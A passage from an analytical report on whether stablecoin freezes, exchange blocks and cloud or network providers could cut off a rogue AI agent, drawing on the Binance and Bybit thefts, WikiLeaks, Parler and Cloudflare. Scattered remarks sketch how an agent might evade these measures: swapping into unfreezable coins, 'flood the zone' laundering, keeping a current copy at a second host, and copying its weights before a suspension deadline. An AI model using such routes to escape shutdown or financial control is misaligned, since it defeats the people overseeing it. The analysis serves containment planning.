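The attacker had evidently planned for the freezes. According to Chainalysis, the attacker moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet used to exchange them for coins that no issuer could freeze. Over nearly 20 minutes, the attacker converted $325 million of them into ether. Ten minutes later the attacker sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, probably hoping to move it before issuers could blacklist the addresses, but the freezes came sooner than the attacker seems to have expected.

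That is about $16 million a minute. At that rate, the attacker could have converted nearly $1 billion more in another hour, though at worsening prices. So Tether's and Circle's speed probably saved a lot of money, even if the mix of tokens explains most of the contrast with Bybit.

The attacker spent $325 million on ether worth $285 million, a loss of $40 million, or about 12%. TRM's data give almost the same result. According to those data, the attacker paid 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether, or roughly $2,650 each, when ether traded for between $2,300 and $2,350. At those prices, the ether was worth between $281 million and $287 million.

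The attacker also used the 60 million USDT sent to Aave as collateral to borrow about 19,760 ether, worth some $46 million. A thief has no reason to repay such a loan, so the attacker in effect exchanged $60 million in stablecoins for $46 million in ether, a loss of about 23%. Aave then froze the affected markets, so the attacker could no longer use this method.

It would be a mistake to treat 12% as the general cost of leaving stablecoins. A large order uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to accept worse ones. The simplest kind of automated crypto market shows how strongly this depends on size. Such a market is a pool containing two tokens, and it sets the price by keeping the product of the two balances constant. If the pool holds *D* dollars in stablecoins and a buyer pays in *x* dollars for ether, the fraction lost compared with the starting price, before fees, is

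*x* / (*D* + *x*).

In a pool with $10 million on the stablecoin side, a buyer would lose about 12% on a purchase of $1.4 million and about 0.01% on a purchase of $1,000. The formula describes the general effect, not these trades, because the attacker mostly traded through UniswapX, where market makers and other professionals compete to fill orders. The attacker also had to hurry. Someone with a month could have split the same sum into many small orders and let the market recover between them.

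The professionals who took the attacker's USDT may also have demanded a discount because Tether could freeze the tokens after they accepted them, but the evidence suggests that this was a minor part of the cost. A Bitquery analysis cited by Novaknown found that the hacker lost about $119 million on bad prices. Most of that money went to people who profit when a big order disturbs prices. Arbitrage traders and bots took $59.9 million, the people who assemble and confirm Ethereum's blocks took $29.5 million, and those who supply tokens to the pools took $20.2 million. The professionals who filled the orders kept only about $6.7 million.

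Bitquery's total is about three times the $40 million loss on the main conversion, so it presumably covers more trades or uses a different benchmark. Both figures are costs of trading hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. An AI agent converting $1,000 of USDT into ether to protect its server budget would pay ordinary fees and lose hardly anything by moving the price. Its main risk would be that Tether froze the tokens before it sold them.

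### Who raised the alarm, and why this was an easy case

In Chowdhary's timeline, the first person to contact an issuer was Monahan, a member of SEAL, a group of security specialists outside Binance. Monahan had suspected a theft from the movements of the money 37 minutes before Binance said anything in public. Weeks and Kharif report that Binance and the US government both asked for the freezes, and Circle said it acted in coordination with law enforcement. The two accounts are consistent if Monahan gave the first warning and the formal requests followed.

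The decision to freeze was easier than usual. Binance could confirm that it hadn't authorised the transfers, and it set up a response team that grew to about 100 people and worked with the FBI and the Secret Service. Nobody with a plausible claim to the money was going to call the withdrawals legitimate. An issuer could have explained freezing the wrong address for an hour without much trouble, but waiting for certainty might have let a billion dollars go.

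The addresses were also easy to find. The stolen coins went directly from well-known Binance wallets to new ones, in public transfers that anyone with the right software could follow. More than half of the USDT that Tether eventually froze was in a single wallet, which it blacklisted at 21:01.

The case was harder than most in one respect, because the attackers were skilled and had prepared. TRM Labs attributed the theft "with high confidence" to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Chainalysis came to the same view. Two days after the theft, the FBI named the unit as responsible, according to CNA's *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $6.3 billion hack* (2026). North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement.

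Issuers would probably have few of the same advantages against a rogue AI agent. If the agent earned its money by selling services, there would be no victim to report a loss and no hacked wallet from which to start tracing. If it stole, the sums might be too small to prompt a large response. The Binance case shows what issuers can do once somebody has given them an address and a good reason to freeze it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anybody would find an agent's addresses, or how an issuer would respond to a doubtful report about a few thousand dollars.

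### The part AI played

In the Binance theft, AI was a tool that the attackers turned against its owner. Chowdhary summarizes the security report that Binance released on November 3. On October 20 the attackers used an employee's hacked computer and Binance's internal AI tool to compromise two engineers who worked on the exchange's wallet systems. On October 29 they obtained a credential for installing software on Binance's servers and used it to enter the system that signs withdrawals.

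Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model autonomously planned or executed the theft, according to its report. That doesn't rule out the possibility, but the FBI and both tracing companies blame a state hacking unit, and none of the evidence suggests that an AI system acted on its own. The theft is therefore evidence of how well freezes work against human thieves.

### The money since

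Freezes after the first night added little to the total. TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen at 00:30 on October 30, and Elliptic's count in early November works out at about $2.8 billion. In an opinion article on November 24, Traina, who runs a crypto wallet maker, still put the total between $2.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

Binance said it would absorb the loss itself, so customers did not bear it. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that by November 1, Binance had replaced about 95% of the stolen crypto from corporate, emergency and insurance funds. Withdrawals had resumed by then, and customers had taken out $3.6 billion more than they put in.

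The freezes reduce Binance's loss only if the issuers return the value to it, and Tether can take many months to burn frozen coins and reissue them. Even if Binance recovers everything in its November 3 count, it will still have lost about $3.5 billion. Any further recovery would have to come from coins that no issuer can freeze. Redbord told EconoTimes that this now depended on whether investigators could find the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it.

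## How exchanges flag and block wallets

Unlike a stablecoin issuer, an exchange can refuse any coin, including bitcoin and ether, but only once someone sends it there. Exchange blocks are therefore the main way for companies to stop money that a thief has already moved out of stablecoins, such as the bitcoin and ether left over from the Binance theft.

### From a label to a refusal

The process usually starts at an analytics firm such as TRM Labs, Chainalysis or Elliptic, which sells exchanges access to a database linking addresses to owners or crimes. After the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, TRM Labs tagged the addresses involved as "Hacked" or "Stolen Funds" and created an entry called "Bybit Exploiter Feb 2025" to track the money, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*.

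The firm's software then follows each payment out of a labelled address and labels the receiving addresses too, because thieves rarely leave coins where they first put them.

When a customer deposits coins at an exchange, the exchange's screening software traces them backwards through earlier payments. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) explains that an analyst can do this, possibly all the way to the coins' creation. The software then scores the deposit by how closely it is connected to anything on the list. TRM Labs' *2025 TRM Wrapped* names three kinds of connection: ownership exposure, where the sending address belongs to a flagged party; counterparty exposure, where the address has dealt directly with one; and indirect exposure, where there are other addresses in between. TRM Labs checks for indirect exposure only in its severe and high-risk categories, which is sensible because anyone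 who uses crypto for long will have some distant connection to a crime.

The exchange decides what to do with the score. It might let low-scoring deposits through, have software hold the high-scoring ones, and leave the rest to its compliance staff.

Screening can only catch addresses that someone has already labelled. After two large thefts in April 2026, TRM Labs advised exchanges in *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) to check that month's deposits again 30 days later, because analysts were still working out which addresses belonged to the thieves. By then a customer could have sold the coins and left the exchange. TRM Labs also warned that checking only the address that sent the deposit will miss money that passed through other wallets first.

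### Deposits, accounts and withdrawals

Anyone can send coins on a blockchain without the recipient's consent, so an exchange can't stop a deposit from arriving. It blocks a deposit by not adding the coins to the customer's balance. The customer then can't trade the coins on the exchange, which holds them until it returns them or hands them to the authorities.

Freezing an account goes further than blocking a deposit, because it locks everything the customer keeps at the exchange. If a customer with $5,000 on the exchange receives $500 of flagged ether, blocking the deposit ties up $500, while freezing the account ties up the full $5,500.

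The exchange can also let the customer keep trading but refuse withdrawals. This is its last chance to act, and it works even after the customer has traded the flagged coins for something else, because the exchange still controls whatever the customer bought.

A block is effective mainly where people convert crypto into bank money. They can swap one cryptocurrency for another on decentralised exchanges, which are blockchain programs that trade without holding anyone's coins or asking for identification. But to receive bank money, they need someone with a bank account to pay it into another account. An exchange that does this normally knows its customer's name and has to satisfy regulators and its own banks. DL News reports that North Korean hackers usually convert what they steal into bitcoin because it is the easiest asset to swap for cash, but they still have to find someone to do the swap.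 Some of those people are private brokers, who may ask fewer questions than an exchange.

A rogue AI agent might never need bank money, since it could pay a cloud host directly in crypto. The host, however, has to pay for electricity and staff, so it would probably take the agent's coins to an exchange. If exchanges started blocking those deposits, the host would have a reason to turn the agent away. (This is an inference, and it assumes that someone has labelled the agent's addresses.)

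### How taint spreads

Coins that come from a crime are called tainted. Once they mix with other coins, an exchange needs a rule for deciding how much of a later payment counts as tainted.

Take a wallet that holds 90 clean coins, receives 10 stolen ones and then sends 20 coins to a shopkeeper.

- Under the poison rule, any stolen coin taints everything it mixes with, so all 20 count as stolen.
- Under the haircut rule, each payment carries the same proportion of stolen coins as the wallet. The wallet is 10% stolen, so 2 of the 20 count as stolen.
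- Under first-in-first-out, coins leave in the order they arrived. The 20 come from the original 90, so none count as stolen.

More generally, suppose a wallet receives *c* clean coins, then *s* stolen ones, and then sends *x* coins. The poison rule counts all *x* coins as stolen, and the haircut rule counts *x* × *s* / (*c* + *s*). First-in-first-out counts none if *x* is at most *c*, and *x* − *c* otherwise.

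| Rule | Counted as stolen in the 20 sent | Counted as stolen in the 80 left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Haircut | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First-in-first-out | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The shopkeeper may have done nothing except sell a laptop. Under the poison rule, an exchange could refuse all 20 coins, even though the thief stole only 10. Under the haircut rule, the shopkeeper's deposit is 10% tainted, and whether the exchange blocks it depends on the percentage the exchange sets as its limit. First-in-first-out clears the shopkeeper, and the wallet's next 70 coins are clean too, but whoever receives the 10 after that gets only stolen coins and could be just as innocent. First-in-first-out therefore concentrates the harm on fewer people.

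It also depends heavily on the order in which coins arrive. If the 10 stolen coins had reached the wallet before the 90 clean ones, half of the shopkeeper's 20 would count as stolen. *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020), a survey of tracing methods, rates first-in-first-out as more precise than the other two rules but warns that the order may be wrong.

The differences grow as the coins move. Say the shopkeeper puts the 20 coins into a wallet with 180 clean ones. The poison rule now taints all 200, as well as the 80 left in the first wallet, so a theft of 10 coins has tainted 280. Under the haircut rule the shopkeeper's wallet is only 1% tainted, but that percentage never falls to zero however often the coins change hands. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) tested both rules on a couple of major bitcoin thefts from 2014. By 2017, more than 90% of the wallets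 in use were tainted, so an exchange that refused every tainted deposit would have lost almost all its customers.

*Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) considers the haircut rule more practical than the poison rule, but finds that it still taints too many transactions to be very useful for tracking. An exchange can ignore small percentages, but a thief can then stay under the limit by mixing stolen coins with enough clean ones.

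The rules are conventions for deciding who bears the loss. None of them shows which coins moved, because coins in one balance are interchangeable. This is especially clear on Ethereum, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* compares to a bank account with a running balance.

Courts can still accept tracing through mixed coins. In a 2026 fraud case described in Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders*, a judge accepted an expert's report that a victim's bitcoin had kept its identity through several pooled wallets before it reached the exchange Huobi, now called HTX, and kept a freezing order in place on that basis. At that stage, the victim had to show only a good arguable case, a lower standard than at trial.

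### The Bybit theft

The theft from Bybit on February 21, 2025 tested exchanges' ability to block stolen funds that stablecoin issuers could do little about. It was the largest crypto theft until the Binance theft. Chainalysis estimated that it made up roughly 40% of all crypto stolen that year, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025).

Bybit was moving ether from a cold wallet to a hot one. Hacken, a blockchain security company, explains that attackers had planted malicious code in the web interface Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. They took about 401,000 ether and other tokens tied to ether, worth around $1.5 billion in total.

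The Bybit attackers first got rid of the tokens that someone might freeze. The Record's *North Korea's Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit* cites Elliptic's finding that the attackers swapped hundreds of millions of dollars' worth for ether within minutes. They then split the ether among 50 wallets, with about 10,000 ether in each, and began emptying them one by one.

Researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to Hacken, and in one case an exchange froze about $150,000 that reached it. But the attackers kept creating more addresses. TRM Labs estimated that they had laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours and more than $400 million by February 26. Nick Carlsen, its North Korea specialist, described the method as "flood the zone", in which the thieves make so many rapid transfers on so many platforms that compliance teams can't keep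 up. An AI agent could presumably do the same.

On February 26, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit hack. *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) lists 51 Ethereum addresses and "encourages" private companies to block transactions with or derived from them. The request covers exchanges, analytics firms, decentralised services, the bridges that move value between blockchains, and the operators of the computers through which wallets connect to a blockchain.

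This was a request, so a company that ignored it would not have broken a legal order, though American companies already had a separate duty under the sanctions on North Korea. The FBI said the thieves had spread the money across thousands of addresses, so most of the money to block was "derived from" the 51 addresses on the list. But the notice doesn't define "derived from". A company that applied the poison rule would have had to block a great many innocent people, while one that applied a haircut rule with a generous limit might have let much of the money through.

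### What companies froze

By the Sunday after the theft, Bybit said that companies had frozen or recovered $42.89 million, about 3% of the stolen funds. Invezz's *Bybit hack update* (2025) lists some of the freezes and restrictions. Tether froze 181,000 USDT, the swap service ChangeNOW froze 34 ether worth $97,000, FixedFloat blocked $120,000 in stablecoins, and Avalanche restricted bitcoin worth about $37,000. These come to $435,000, or 1% of Bybit's total, so other companies or other actions must account for nearly all of it.

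Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says $40 million of the frozen and recovered money was at centralised exchanges, which are run by companies. That figure is hard to check against Bybit's list. Of all the money Bybit has reported stopping, more than half was stopped in the first three days.

In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that another $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. If those amounts don't overlap, they come to $78.9 million, or a little over 5% of the theft. By then, Bybit had sued North Korea in an American court and obtained an order barring the unidentified holders of the traced assets from moving them.

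### The services that kept trading

On the evening of the theft, Bybit asked eXch, an exchange that did not check its customers' identities, to block the thieves' addresses. eXch refused, saying that Bybit had previously labelled it "high-risk" and that it was hard to see why Bybit now expected its cooperation. An administrator later told The Record that eXch had blacklisted the addresses after Bybit explained the situation the next day. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said that the trading was still going on that Monday and that more than $75 million had already gone through eXch. Elliptic later raised its estimate to about $200 million, more than twice what Bybit says it has frozen and recovered altogether. The German authorities eventually shut eXch down.

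THORChain handled much more. It is a decentralised service for swapping coins on one blockchain for coins on another, such as ether for bitcoin. TRM Labs found that the vast majority of the stolen money went through THORChain between February 24 and March 2, even though Bybit had thanked it on the first weekend for blocking the blacklisted addresses. This may be because such services consist of a website and the underlying blockchain code, as DL News points out. The website can reject an address while the code still serves anyone who reaches it another way.

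THORChain's developers and the people who run its network maintain that it has no central operator and cannot reject transactions. TRM Labs disputes this, citing public remarks by members of the project. THORChain again handled stolen funds in April 2026, after thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a decentralised finance project. Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $75 million of it. The thieves then converted some $175 million into bitcoin, mostly through THORChain. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that other parts of the industry were scrambling to block the thieves at the time.

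Decentralised services can screen. Chainflip, which offers similar swaps, works with Elliptic to block flagged addresses. But DL News describes Chainflip and THORChain as the only decentralised services with enough money in them to turn such large amounts into bitcoin, so THORChain's willingness to trade was enough to get around Chainflip's refusal. A rogue agent changing a few hundred dollars would have many more places to go than thieves with a billion, because almost any service could handle the amount. (This too is an inference.)

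### What became untraceable

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running estimates of where the money was. "Gone dark" means that investigators could no longer follow it.

| | March 20, 2025 | About July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 88.87% | 32.78% |
| Gone dark | 7.59% | 62.04% |
| Frozen | 3.54% | 5.18% |

Of the $1.4 billion total, investigators lost track of about $760 million in roughly four months, while the amount frozen rose by about $23 million. The March figures come from ForkLog and the later ones from Cryptonews' *Greece makes first crypto seizure*.

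By March 20, the thieves had converted 86.29% of the ether into bitcoin and started to use mixers, services that pool many people's coins and pay them out again so that outsiders can't match senders to recipients. In February, TRM Labs had thought the haul was too large for ordinary mixers. That may have been right for the first few days, but the thieves could take longer.

Investigators could trace most of the money in March, but this did little to help Bybit recover it because the money was at addresses that no company controlled. They could only wait for it to reach an exchange willing to freeze it, which sometimes happened. Months after the theft, the Greek anti-money-laundering authority noticed a suspicious transaction, connected the wallet to the Bybit thieves with help from Chainalysis, and froze the funds. This was the first crypto seizure in Greece.

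### Alert networks

Thieves usually move money before exchanges hear of the theft. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) reports on 60 attacks studied by Blockaid, which sells crypto security software. The thieves moved the funds in a median of 17 minutes, and victims recovered 0.8% of the $1.18 billion they lost.

TRM Labs started the Beacon Network in August 2025 to spread warnings faster. TRM Labs (2025) named 20 founding members, including the exchanges Coinbase, Binance, Kraken and OKX and the payment companies PayPal and Stripe. ChangeNOW and HTX also joined. By spring 2026 the network had more than 30 members. Basic membership is free for exchanges that TRM Labs has verified, and paying partners can see every flagged address and its history.

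Only approved "flaggers", who include vetted police agencies, partner companies and security researchers, can add an address. Once a flagger has marked an address, the network automatically traces the money and labels the wallets that receive it. When labelled funds arrive at a member's platform, the network automatically sends an alert, and the member decides whether to hold the deposit while it reviews the case. TRM Labs' announcement sets no fixed length for these holds, so customers could wait much longer at one exchange than at another.

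Automatic labelling also spreads mistakes faster. If a flagger marks the wrong address, every member could receive alerts within minutes about the owner's money and the money of people the owner has paid.

The reported results all come from TRM Labs, which sells the tracing software behind the network. Its *What is Beacon Network?* describes one case in which exchanges froze $1.5 million from a global scam and another in which investigators located $800,000 for return to victims. It also mentions a bridge that blocked every attempt by flagged scam addresses to use it. These are selected successes, and TRM Labs doesn't report how many alerts came too late or how many customers members held up by mistake.

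In November 2026 TRM Labs added Beacon Concierge, a service that traces stolen funds for police agencies, prepares the evidence and sends urgent freeze requests to the right companies. Jones (2026), in *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto*, relays the company's claim that the service had helped 14 agencies in 10 countries freeze more than $35 million in 15 cases. That averages about $2.3 million a case, a large sum for scam victims but a tiny fraction of the amount stolen from Bybit.

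Beacon's listed priorities are North Korean hackers and IT workers, ransomware, terrorist financing, scams and payments for child sexual abuse material. A rogue agent that stole or defrauded people might fall under one of these. If the agent earned its money honestly, none of them would apply, and a flagger who wanted to stop it would first have to persuade TRM Labs that running without an owner justified an alert.

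## How cloud and network companies drop customers

Freezes and blocks stop an agent only once it can't pay its bills. The companies that supply its computers and connections can act more directly, but their services differ greatly, and withdrawing most of those services doesn't stop the customer's programs.

### Hosts, attack protection and domain names

Many companies help deliver a single web page. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare, lists eleven kinds of participant, from the people who write the page to the browser that displays it. He points out that any of them could regulate what appears online. Cloudflare is somewhere in the middle of the list. The cases below mostly involve compute hosts, services that protect websites from attack, and companies that handle domain names.

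A compute host can stop a customer's program at once by shutting down the machine it runs on. To start again, the customer needs another host and a copy of its program and data that the first host doesn't control. A simple website can move in hours, while a large service built around one host's tools may need weeks.

Cloudflare's main business is protecting websites. It runs a reverse proxy, so a visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare instead of to the website's own server. Cloudflare filters out hostile traffic, answers from a stored copy of the page if it has one, and otherwise fetches the page from the server. The hostile traffic is often a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many hijacked computers send requests at once so that real visitors can't get through.

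If Cloudflare withdraws this protection, the server behind it and every program on it keep running. The operator can send visitors straight to the server or hire another company to protect it. Prince had long argued that dropping a website only made it slower and easier to attack. By 2017 he thought this argument was becoming less relevant, because attacks had grown so large that they would knock an unprotected site with enemies offline. Even then, the attackers, not Cloudflare, make the site unreachable, and its server still works when the attack ends.

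The third service is the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. IEEE Spectrum's *WikiLeaks Demonstrates Web Resiliency* explains that a visitor's internet provider usually keeps a copy of that address and periodically refreshes it from the name servers the website's owner has chosen. If the company running those name servers drops the website, the name stops working gradually as the stored copies expire. Anyone who knows the numerical address can still connect.

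A website owner can replace a name-server company within hours, but losing the domain name itself is worse. Registrars sell domain names to the public, and a registry manages all the names with a given ending, such as .org. An owner dropped by a registrar can try to move the name to another one, but if the registry removes the name, the owner has to start again under a different ending.

An AI agent that only sends requests to other people's websites needs neither a domain name nor protection from DDoS attacks. It would need them if it ran a website of its own, perhaps to sell services, and losing them could then cost it customers. (This is an inference, as are the other remarks about AI agents in this section.)

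The same company can sell all three services. Cloudflare mostly protects servers that belong to others, but it also stores content and runs programs for some customers and, like any other host, can switch those off.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, lost its host and then its name servers in the same week. It had begun releasing US diplomatic cables in late November 2010, using machines at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, while attackers disrupted its regular Swedish host, Bahnhof.

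AWS took WikiLeaks down on the morning of December 1, according to the internet security company Netcraft. A US Senate committee had contacted Amazon about the site the day before, though Amazon denied that this was the reason. AWS doesn't seem to have given any warning.

In a statement that Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces, AWS said that it didn't screen customers in advance but expected them to follow its terms, which required them to control the rights to their content and not to injure anyone with it. AWS argued that WikiLeaks broke these terms because it did not own the cables and could not have carefully removed the names of people at risk from 250,000 documents. Boing Boing replied that American law gives the government no copyright in its own documents, which makes the first reason look weak. The second is more serious, since human rights organisations had written to WikiLeaks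 asking it not to expose people who might be persecuted.

The Washington Times (2010) reported that the WikiLeaks site was down for some hours on Wednesday and then returned to Bahnhof. WikiLeaks soon added a second server at OVH, a French host.

Late on Thursday, EveryDNS, the American company that ran WikiLeaks' name servers, stopped directing visitors to wikileaks.org. It said it took no position on the content. Attackers targeting WikiLeaks were flooding EveryDNS's systems, which threatened service to almost 500,000 other websites. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reports that the site was offline for several hours and came back on Friday under a Swiss domain, wikileaks.ch.

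The new name also relied on EveryDNS, which disabled it around noon on Friday. *WikiLeaks Remains Online Even as Nervous DNS Providers Back Away* (Rashid, 2010) reports that WikiLeaks promptly switched to German, Dutch and Finnish domain names, while supporters shared the numerical addresses of its servers. It also reports that when a French minister demanded that French hosts stop serving the site, OVH said that closing it was a matter for the courts and asked a judge to rule. By December 10, according to IEEE Spectrum, WikiLeaks listed 1,559 copies of its site around the world.

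So WikiLeaks lost a few hours each time. It already had a relationship with another host, and its documents were easy to copy. A rogue agent that kept a current copy of itself at a second host could recover at least as quickly, because it wouldn't have to wait for visitors to find its new address.

### Amazon and Parler

AWS had a much greater effect on Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS said that for weeks it had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had not dealt with them adequately. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

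On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. on January 10. AWS said that Parler had no effective way of complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler, which had claimed 15 million accounts, went offline the night of the suspension.

Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to make AWS restore the service while the case went on. The company claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter against a competitor, broken its contract and wrongfully interfered with Parler's business. It didn't claim a violation of free speech, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

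The contract claim matters most for other customers. Parler cited a clause that let either side end the agreement if the other committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. But the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend an account, which it had whenever it determined that the customer was in breach. The 30-day period therefore did not protect a customer that had broken the rules, and Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke them.

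On January 21 Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction. She found that Parler was unlikely to win on any of its three claims, and she called its evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter "dwindlingly slight". AWS did not host Twitter's main service at the time. Parler said it faced extinction, but it conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein added that the public interest did not favour forcing AWS to host violent posts so soon after the riot. The ruling came ten days after Parler had gone offline and left the lawsuit undecided.

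*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a commentary on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that every hosting agreement reserves a similar right to suspend or terminate. One of its two contributors thought it was unfair that AWS could escape the 30-day clause so easily. Goldman had less sympathy for Parler and blamed it for relying on a single supplier for something so critical. He also suspected that AWS's own internet providers imposed similar rules on AWS. If so, a host that refused to drop a dangerous customer could face pressure from its own internet providers.

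These terms would give a host ample grounds to drop a rogue agent. The AWS policy in the Parler case prohibited activities that "may be harmful to others, our operations or reputation", which would seem to cover any agent dangerous enough to worry about.

Parler returned on February 15, five weeks after AWS suspended it. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that in the meantime it had a bare-bones web page through a Russian-owned service. SkySilk, a cloud host in Los Angeles, finally took Parler on, and its chief executive rejected "the role of being the judge, jury, and executioner" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). Access was intermittent on the first day, and Apple and Google still kept Parler's app out of their stores. Users' old posts were also missing (SiliconANGLE, 2021, *Right-leaning social network Parler is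 back online after finding new web host*).

The same host dropped both WikiLeaks and Parler, but WikiLeaks was back online in hours, while Parler took weeks. A social network with millions of accounts is much harder to rebuild than a collection of documents, and by January 2021 the largest technology companies had all turned Parler away. How long a dropped customer stays offline therefore depends heavily on what it has to move and who else will host it.

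An agent might be closer to WikiLeaks in this respect. Suppose it runs on a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), each stored in one byte. The files come to one terabyte, which takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a host gave it as much notice as AWS gave Parler, the agent could copy itself elsewhere about ten times before the deadline. Finding another host with suitable machines might take longer than the copying.

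### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Cloudflare has dropped three notorious websites for what they published, even though Prince kept arguing that it shouldn't have the power to do so.

The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, was the first, in August 2017. Earlier that week GoDaddy, a registrar, had given it 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Cloudflare then stopped protecting the site and stopped answering DNS requests for it. Prince announced this later the same day and said the tipping point was a claim by the people behind the site that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. In an email to staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he wrote that these people were "assholes and I'd had enough".

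Two years later, Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the site had quickly come back with the help of a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process. The site evidently had some trouble staying up, since New America reported in November 2017 that it had moved to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. By August 2019, it was openly available again and boasting that it had more readers than ever.

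The man suspected of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, in August 2019 appeared to have posted a manifesto on the forum 8chan just before the attack. Earlier attackers had used the site in the same way. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called it "lawless by design" and gave it until midnight to find protection from another company. CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For 'Cesspool Of Hate' 8Chan After El Paso Shooting* reported that the site went down early on Monday. Prince had little doubt that it would return, and it did.

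The third was Kiwi Farms, a site notorious for stalking and harassment. According to Fortune (2022), Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, started an online campaign to get Cloudflare to drop it. Cloudflare at first refused, but on September 3, 2022, it announced in *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) that it had blocked the site. The announcement does not mention any advance notice. Cloudflare denied that it was giving in to the campaign. It said that threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours to the point of "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life", and that the police were moving too slowly.

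Cloudflare had never hosted Kiwi Farms. Visitors who came through its network saw a notice from Cloudflare, but Cloudflare could not turn off the site's server, which belonged to someone else. Cloudflare expected the site to find other infrastructure, as the Daily Stormer and 8chan had done.

### Prince's objection

Prince's central complaint in 2017 was about due process. Prince argued that people should know a system's rules when they use it, and that decisions under those rules should be public and not arbitrary. Prince also argued that courts and legislators, not companies, have the legitimacy to decide what the public may read. Prince admitted that the Daily Stormer decision did not meet this standard. Fortune (2017) reported that the internal email called the decision "arbitrary" and acknowledged that Prince personally had too much power over what appears online.

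Another objection was that Cloudflare was leaving the removal to criminals. The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could attack the site. Prince also worried about concentration, because Cloudflare already handled about 10% of internet requests and he expected that anyone publishing online would soon need one of a handful of giant networks.

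The decision also affected other customers. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak wrote in August 2022 that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, and again after it dropped 8chan, many more authoritarian governments asked it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications back to it. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of requests. Still, it describes a concrete consequence that a firm might easily overlook when it drops a customer nobody likes.

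Cloudflare's policy treats each kind of service differently. Cloudflare may remove content that it hosts if the content is illegal or harmful, including malware and the systems that control it. It will not end protection against attacks merely because it finds a website repugnant, just as a telephone company doesn't cut off a customer for saying racist things. It does end protection for people under sanctions and for some content that is illegal in the United States, and it follows legal orders. For basic services such as DNS, it generally fights even those orders, because a restriction there affects the whole world.

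Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms three days after publishing this policy. It insisted that the policy still stood and that the case set no precedent. It seems more likely that Cloudflare hadn't allowed for an emergency in which the legal process was too slow than that it was being hypocritical. Cloudflare said afterwards that infrastructure companies needed a way to work quickly with legal authorities when lives were in danger, and that none existed.

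Under its policy *Our approach to abuse*, Cloudflare forwards complaints about websites that it protects but doesn't host to the website's operator and its host, and gives the host the server's IP address. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and other online abuse, calls this part of the policy "troublesome". It leaves the host to decide whether to act, and the host may not care.

Against a rogue agent, forwarding could be worth more than dropping. A reverse proxy hides the server's real address from outsiders, but Cloudflare itself knows it. If an agent sold services through a protected website, dropping it would leave the program running and might prompt it to move. Telling the host where to look could get the program switched off. The operator's copy of the complaint would be a problem, since the operator would be the agent. (Cloudflare lets people ask it not to forward certain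 kinds of complaint to the operator.)

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

All these disputes were about publishing. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off storage and AI services that a customer was using for its own internal work, which is closer to what a host would have to do to shut out an AI agent.

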